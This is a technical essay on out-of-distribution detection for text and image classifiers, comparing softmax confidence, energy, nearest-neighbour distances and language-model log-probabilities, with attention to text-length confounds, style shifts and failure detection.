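Text length can badly damage a detector that uses the log-probability of a text, a score that belongs to neither family. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the text's log-probability is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. It seems a natural ID score because text like the training data should be more probable.

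*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports an AUROC close to 0% for a language model fine-tuned on IMDB reviews, with SST-2 as the OOD data, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. The score is a sum of token log-probabilities. Each token adds a negative number, so long texts get low totals whatever their content. Suppose IMDB tokens have an average log-probability of −3 and SST-2 tokens −4. A 231-token review then totals −693 and a ten-token phrase −40, so the phrase scores much higher even though its tokens are less probable.

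Dividing each score by the number of tokens restores the right order, −3 against −4. In the real experiment, a per-token version of the score had an AUROC of 96.9% on the same pair of datasets.

If the datasets had been swapped, the summed score would presumably have looked excellent, because the long IMDB reviews would have been the OOD texts and received low totals. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a detector detects anything besides length when the in-distribution and OOD texts differ in length.

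Dividing by length doesn't remove every problem either. On the examples with "and true is true" appended, the per-token score had an AUROC of 19.6%, far worse than chance. Repeated phrases are easy for language models to predict, so the repetitions raised the per-token average.

KNN distances don't have this obvious fault, because their formula doesn't include the number of tokens. Text length can affect them only through the encoder, and there is no simple number to divide by to correct for that.

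### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the average training vector from every vector to remove the common direction that long texts move towards. Subtraction alone does not change Euclidean distances, so centring affects KNN only because the detector then scales the vectors to length 1.

Centring and rescaling the embeddings did not remove the effect of length in Liu and Shu's experiment. Afterwards, the average cosine between truncated DeBERTa embeddings was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. The corresponding distances are 1.15, 1.40 and 1.17, so medium-length comments are now the furthest apart. A KNN detector might therefore raise most of its false alarms on texts of ordinary length.

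Rescaling after centring can also reverse a real difference. Liu and Shu re-examined stories from an experiment in which some writers received an idea from an AI system. The stories by these writers were more alike than the others, but all three encoders made them appear less alike after centring and rescaling. Their embeddings lay close to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and stretching these to length 1 magnified small differences. The most typical ID texts also lie close to the average, so centring and rescaling could make them look unusual for the same reason.

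A length-matched reference set avoids this by comparing each input only with stored texts of similar length. Liu and Shu similarly computed similarities within five length groups, divided at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, though for a different question. With DeBERTa, this reduced a spurious difference between conservative and liberal comments from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09, which could easily be chance. If the store for KNN is split into five equal groups, k should also be divided by five to keep k/n the same.

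Matching by length fails when the training data contain no texts of similar length. SST-2 contains hardly any texts as long as a 231-word review, so a detector that uses it as training data must either compare the review with much shorter texts or flag it for its length alone. Flagging it may be reasonable, since the classifier was trained on few, if any, texts that long, but a word count could also identify it.

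Setting a separate threshold for each length group keeps the whole store and changes only the cut-off. In the earlier example, accepting 95% of ID texts within each group gives thresholds of 0.349 for short texts and 0.175 for long ones, so the detector catches the long OOD text at 0.25. Similarly, when Kelly and Smyth calibrated confidence separately for different lengths, the average gap between predicted and actual error fell from 0.37 to 0.23 percentage points.

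Each length group needs enough held-out ID texts to set its threshold reliably. With only 100, a threshold meant to flag 5% of ID texts could easily flag from 2% to 10% of new ones. AUROC compares texts across groups, so each distance must first be converted to a common scale, such as its percentile among ID texts of similar length.

Separate thresholds are probably the best option to try first, since they need no change to the encoder or the store. But they can't restore information that pooling has lost, so they won't separate long ID and OOD texts that have nearly the same vectors.

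Changing the encoder might reduce the effect of text length. Xiao and colleagues trained encoders to treat a repeated sentence as equivalent to the original. This raised MiniLM's average score on a set of document-search tasks from 0.126 to 0.182, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues instead adjusted the temperature of the attention. Neither group tested OOD detection.

### A controlled test

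A direct test of KNN would vary length while keeping the source and topics the same. It could use long comments from six forums on one website:

1. Keep only comments of at least 150 words. Use four forums as ID classes and the other two as OOD data.
2. Train one classifier on the first ten words of each ID comment, another on the first 150, and a third on random lengths in between. Repeat each with five seeds.
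3. Cut unseen comments from all six forums to 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words.
4. Compute MSP, energy and KNN scores for every version, using the same classifier for all three.

The most direct measure of drift compares ID comments of one length with different ID comments of another. A score unaffected by length would have an AUROC of 50%. Comparing ID and OOD comments of equal length would show whether longer texts are easier or harder to detect. Comparing long ID comments with short OOD ones, and short ID comments with long OOD ones, would show how much a difference in length helps or hurts detection. To test threshold transfer, one would set the threshold on 150-word ID comments and count how many ten-word ID comments it flags.

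Cutting a comment removes information as well as words. Ten words may not reveal which forum a comment came from, and a classifier should then be less confident. Two extra 150-word versions, borrowed from Gao and colleagues' design, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of information. One repeats the first ten words of a comment 15 times, which adds length without information. The other joins ten-word pieces from 15 comments in the same forum, so its meaning changes more often than a normal comment's does.

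Existing benchmarks allow an easier check. Liu and Shu replaced every comment in their data with a random one of about the same length, which removed any link to politics or date. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between the conservative and liberal groups. For IMDB → SST-2, one could replace each SST-2 text with an unseen IMDB review cut to the same number of words, then run KNN again. If the AUROC stayed near the original 97.8%, shortening the reviews would be enough on its own to produce that result. If it fell to about 50%, KNN must have detected something else about SST-2.

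## Does the type of shift decide which detector is better?

Length is one of several background features that can change while the correct label stays the same. Others include a text's source or tone and a photograph's lighting or style. In the two-class example, the second coordinate represents all of these. If the style of the inputs drifts and a feature vector moves from (3, 0) to (3, 1), then (3, 3), then (3, 10), MSP and the energy score stay the same, while the KNN distance (with k = 2) rises from 0.034 to 0.29, 0.74 and 1.17.

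*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives a general version of this argument. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y for an input x is

p(y | x) ∝ p · p(semantic | y) · p(y)

Because background features don't depend on the label, the first factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. An ideal classifier therefore ignores the background, while an estimate of how common the whole input is still depends on it. The real classifiers in the 2023 text benchmark must have reacted to the background to some extent, because MSP had AUROCs of 76% to 92% on the background pairs.

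### Unfamiliar inputs and likely mistakes

A classifier trained on film reviews will probably correctly label a restaurant review that says "best meal we've had all year" as positive. If KNN flags that review, the flag is useful to someone who wants to know that the reviews now come from a different source, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the label.

A detector can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs or to flag inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. An input that belongs to none of the known classes should be flagged under both goals, because any label is then wrong. But an unfamiliar input that the classifier handles well should be flagged only under the first goal, and a familiar input that it gets wrong only under the second.

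A detector can flag every unfamiliar input and still miss most of the classifier's mistakes. In one experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews correctly labelled 95.5% of new IMDB reviews and 95.4% of Yelp's business reviews. If it received 900 IMDB reviews and 100 Yelp reviews, it would make about 40 mistakes on the IMDB reviews and five on the Yelp reviews. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag exactly the 100 Yelp reviews and catch five of the 45 mistakes, which is no better than picking 100 reviews at random. If accuracy on Yelp were 50% instead, the same detector would catch 50 of about 90 mistakes.

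### Softmax confidence against a language model

The same paper compares the two approaches on 14 pairs of text datasets. For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base as a classifier and scored the texts with MSP. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model of about the same size, on the ID texts and measured density by its average log-probability per token. Averaging avoids the problem with the summed log-probability, which mostly measured length. They did not test KNN.

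Two of the pairs are semantic shifts, made by holding out classes, and MSP did better than the language model on both. Its AUROC was 78.9% against 60.2% with five known categories of HuffPost headlines, and 88.8% against 75.4% with four known classes of Wikipedia entries.

The other 12 pairs are mainly background shifts. Six use the film and business reviews that Baran and colleagues later used, and six use datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The language model was the better detector on 11 of the 12. The paper also reports each classifier's accuracy on the OOD texts. The table below groups the 12 pairs by the change in accuracy and gives the average AUROC (in %) for each group.

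| Accuracy on the OOD texts, compared with ID | Pairs | MSP | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 3 | 52.7 | 87.1 |
| Lower by 0.1 to 5.0 points | 4 | 62.8 | 84.5 |
| Lower by 6.3 to 22.6 points | 5 | 79.9 | 91.0 |

MSP detects a new source mainly when that source lowers the classifier's accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy loss and AUROC is 0.83 for MSP and 0.20 for the language model. These figures are rough because the 12 pairs come from only six datasets, but they affect how to interpret MSP's worst results. Its lowest AUROC, 45.1%, is for a classifier that was seven points more accurate on the OOD texts than on its own ID texts. MSP scored the OOD texts as slightly more ID-like than the ID texts, which is reasonable under the second goal even though it fails the first.

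MSP doesn't detect every kind of damage, however. The test set HANS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. It tests whether classifiers treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other. A classifier that has learned this shortcut will be confident and wrong, and MSP's AUROC was only 55.0%, while the language model's was 98.3%. But when the second sentence repeated the first with one word replaced by its opposite, the language model's AUROC was 4.5%, because repeated text is easy to predict.

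These results don't show how KNN compares with MSP, because the language model works directly on the words, whereas KNN uses the classifier's features, which training has already adapted to the classes. On held-out headline categories, the language model scored 19 points below MSP, but KNN scored six points above MSP on a similar split in the 2023 benchmark. KNN on features from before fine-tuning probably resembles the language model more closely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it was much better than the fine-tuned version on background shift and worse on semantic shift.

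Logit scores do tend to degrade more than nearest-neighbour distances when only the background changes. In Baran and colleagues' results, energy's AUROC fell about ten points more than KNN's from semantic to background shift. Chen and colleagues, however, found no such advantage for KNN.

Background shift between datasets may also be too easy a test. The researchers trained a simple word-count classifier on labelled ID and OOD texts. Its AUROC was at least 96.7% on all 12 background pairs but only 72.0% on the headline categories, where MSP scored higher without any OOD examples. A score can therefore do well on the background pairs just by picking up surface vocabulary.

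The gap may also narrow in larger models. With RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters, MSP did much better on IMDB → Yelp and about the same on the headlines. The paper's tentative explanation is that a larger classifier keeps some background features in its representation. I wouldn't draw a strong conclusion from this, because the improvement appeared on only one pair of datasets.

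### When a blurred dog still counts as a dog

The text benchmarks reward a detector for reacting to a new source. Zhang and colleagues also tested the opposite convention, known as full-spectrum detection. They kept the OOD images of their ImageNet benchmark and added three sets of altered images to the ID side:

- ImageNet-C, from which they took 10,000 images with faults such as blur, covering 15 types at five levels of severity
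- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings
- ImageNet-V2, the newly collected photographs of the same classes

Flagging a blurred photo of a dog as OOD now counts as an error. The AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K. The table shows three of them on a ResNet-50 (AUROC in %). SHE measures how far an input's features lie from a stored template for each class, so it is a distance score, though not a nearest-neighbour one.

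| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

MSP lost the most, dropping 15.2 points on near-OOD data and 12.9 on far-OOD data, compared with 12.6 and 7.9 for SHE. It should have lost the least if style changed the features but not the logits.

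The likely reason is that the classifier is sensitive to style. Its accuracy is 76.2% on the ordinary ID images and 54.4% when the altered ones are included. Altered images make up about half of the enlarged set, so the classifier must get only about a third of them right. The same calculation for MSP gives an AUROC of a little under 50% between altered ID images and near-OOD images. This means that MSP generally rates a restyled image of a known class, such as a dog, as at least as likely to be OOD as an image of an unknown class.

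Zhang and colleagues object to such alarms because a person would not call the dog unknown, and because a system that withholds flagged predictions would throw away correct ones. Both points are fair, but a human reviewer has good reason to look at these images because the classifier mislabels two-thirds of them.

Training can reduce the problem by making the features less sensitive to style. With AugMix, SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on near-OOD data rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the benchmark, while MSP's rose only from 60.8% to 63.1%. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

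The clearest evidence comparing KNN with energy is Park and colleagues' milder test with ImageNet-V2, where KNN's FPR95 rose less than energy's on three of the four networks. Together with SHE's results, this suggests that, on ImageNet, distances are at least as robust to altered ID images as logit scores are. The same test would be useful on text, where a new source often lowers accuracy only slightly.

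### Does covariate shift make detection easier?

Two image studies disagree about this. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a dataset of the same name, made up of images of new classes, and compared it with the restyled images of ImageNet-R. At the same measured similarity to the training images, detectors had a higher AUROC on the restyled images. *ImageNet-OOD* concludes that detectors pick up covariate shift more easily than semantic shift.

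*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead took images from the larger ImageNet-21K and grouped them by the size of their semantic and covariate shifts from ImageNet-1K. Detectors did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift *small*. The size of the semantic shift made little difference for GradNorm and RankFeat.

The two papers measure the size of a shift differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their tests also differ, since ImageNet-R changes the style of known classes, whereas the second study adds a style change to images that are already OOD. A single AUROC for a dataset with both kinds of shift can't show which one the detector responded to.

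### Which score catches more mistakes?

*ImageNet-OOD* also judges detectors by the second goal, which it calls failure detection. The detector should accept ID images that the classifier labels correctly and flag everything else, including misclassified ID images. MSP performed best. Newer detectors offered no substantial improvement over it on OOD data from which the unintended covariate shift had been removed.

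Whether the energy score improves on MSP depends on the detector's purpose. Its gain on ImageNet-OOD came from separating *misclassified* ID images from OOD ones. That helps if the detector is supposed to accept every ID image, but it doesn't help with failure detection, where both kinds of image should be flagged. Energy was worse than MSP at separating correctly classified ID images from OOD ones, which does matter for failure detection.

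The 56 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors* allow the same check for KNN. MSP was slightly better than KNN at separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images, and much better at separating them from misclassified ID images, so it is better at failure detection whatever the mix of OOD and misclassified ID images. If the detector should instead accept misclassified ID images, the same scores put KNN ahead, at least for a network with 76% accuracy.

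This result applies to OOD images from new classes, where every label the classifier assigns is wrong. Under background shift, the classifier labels some OOD inputs correctly, and a detector has to separate those from the mislabelled ones.

### Distance and accuracy in vulnerable code

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested whether nearest-neighbour distance predicts a classifier's mistakes under different shifts. Their classifiers decide whether C or C++ code contains a security flaw. The data are 8,065 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which may differ by only a few characters. For testing, they held out some kinds of fix, some entire software projects, and flaws disclosed in 2024.

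They computed distances with CodeBERT, a language model for code. They transformed its features so that every direction had equal variance, then scored each function as one minus the cosine between its features and those of the nearest training function. The best version used the third layer of the model before fine-tuning and separated shifted code from familiar code with an average AUROC of 73.9%. They selected it from a large grid by its results on these same three shifts, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The choice of k mattered a lot, since no version with k = 100 averaged more than 59.8%.

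The table compares these distances with how often a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier labelled both versions of a function correctly. Guessing would achieve 25%.

| Test code | Mean distance | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | about 0.49 | 39.5% |
| New kind of fix | about 0.65 | 22.5% |
| New project | about 0.65 | 18.9% |
| Later flaws | 0.705 | 19.8% |

Distance distinguishes familiar code from the rest, but it doesn't rank the three shifts by how much they reduce the classifier's accuracy. The later code lies farthest from the training data, yet the classifier does worst on new projects, where its accuracy on single functions is 51.7%, compared with 57.4% on the later code.

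Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute this to repaired functions from new projects lying closer to the average vulnerable training function than to the average repaired one. The classifier wrongly flags just over half of these functions. KNN can't detect this because it ignores the neighbours' labels. The ratio of a repaired function's distances to its nearest vulnerable and nearest repaired neighbours ranked these false alarms with an AUROC of 63.6%. Like a logit score, this ratio measures which class an input resembles more.

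They also argue that results below 25% show a systematic misreading of the repairs. The figures for new projects suggest a simpler explanation, that the classifier mostly couldn't tell the two versions apart. It got 51.7% of functions and 18.9% of pairs right, so it must have given both versions the same label in about 66% of pairs and swapped the labels in only 16%.

When distance is measured with the fine-tuned model, accuracy across all the test code falls from 83.4% in the tenth of functions closest to the training data to 47.9% in the farthest tenth. But distance ranks individual predictions by risk with an AUROC of only 59.3%, because the classifier also makes many mistakes on code close to the training data.

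The distances predicted the mistakes of a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder, even less well, with an AUROC of 55.6%. That model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9% between the nearest and farthest tenths, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. This is good evidence that the model is overconfident on distant code, but it doesn't show that distance finds mistakes better than MSP, because confidence can vary widely between individual predictions even when the average barely changes.

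### Features and probabilities in text generation

A model that translates or chats has no fixed set of classes, so the main concern is usually the quality of its output. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue that feature-based detectors suit these models poorly, for three reasons. Such detectors work best when they treat each class separately, and generated text has no obvious classes. Without classes, the Mahalanobis distance must assume that all the features form a single cluster, which they report is false for text generators. Companies also often offer their models only through an interface that hides the features.

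The first two objections apply much more to the Mahalanobis distance than to KNN, which needs neither classes nor a single cluster. The third applies to both. Logit scores also have difficulties, because a generator chooses each word from a vocabulary about a hundred times larger than a typical set of classes. Darrin and colleagues adapt MSP and energy by averaging them over the generated words, but consider it unclear how well such scores work for text generation.

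Their more important finding is that the two goals can conflict. They gave translation models text in closely related languages, such as Catalan for a Spanish model and Afrikaans for a Dutch one, as well as news, legal and medical text. Some detectors removed inputs that the model translated well and kept others that it translated badly, so filtering made the remaining translations worse on average. An Afrikaans sentence can be almost the same as its Dutch equivalent, so the translation may be perfectly usable even when a detector correctly flags the language as new.

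Mistakes of this kind are serious because the threshold guarantees only that at least 80% of ID inputs pass. A system could reject up to a fifth of its ordinary inputs, and those should be the ones it translates worst.

Their own detector works from the probabilities alone:

1. Run the model on a set of ID texts. For each text, average the probability distributions over the next word across the whole output, and store the result.
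2. Compute the same average, p̄(x), for a new input x.
3. Measure how much p̄(x) differs from each stored average p, and take the smallest difference as the OOD score.

One of their measures of difference is the Fisher-Rao distance:

d(p, p̄) = (2/π) · arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢ · p̄ᵢ)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no words. They report that the detector removes most OOD inputs and improves the average quality of what remains.

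This is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, computed from the model's outputs instead of its features. The usual comparison between KNN and logit scores therefore varies both the information a detector uses and whether it compares an input with stored examples.
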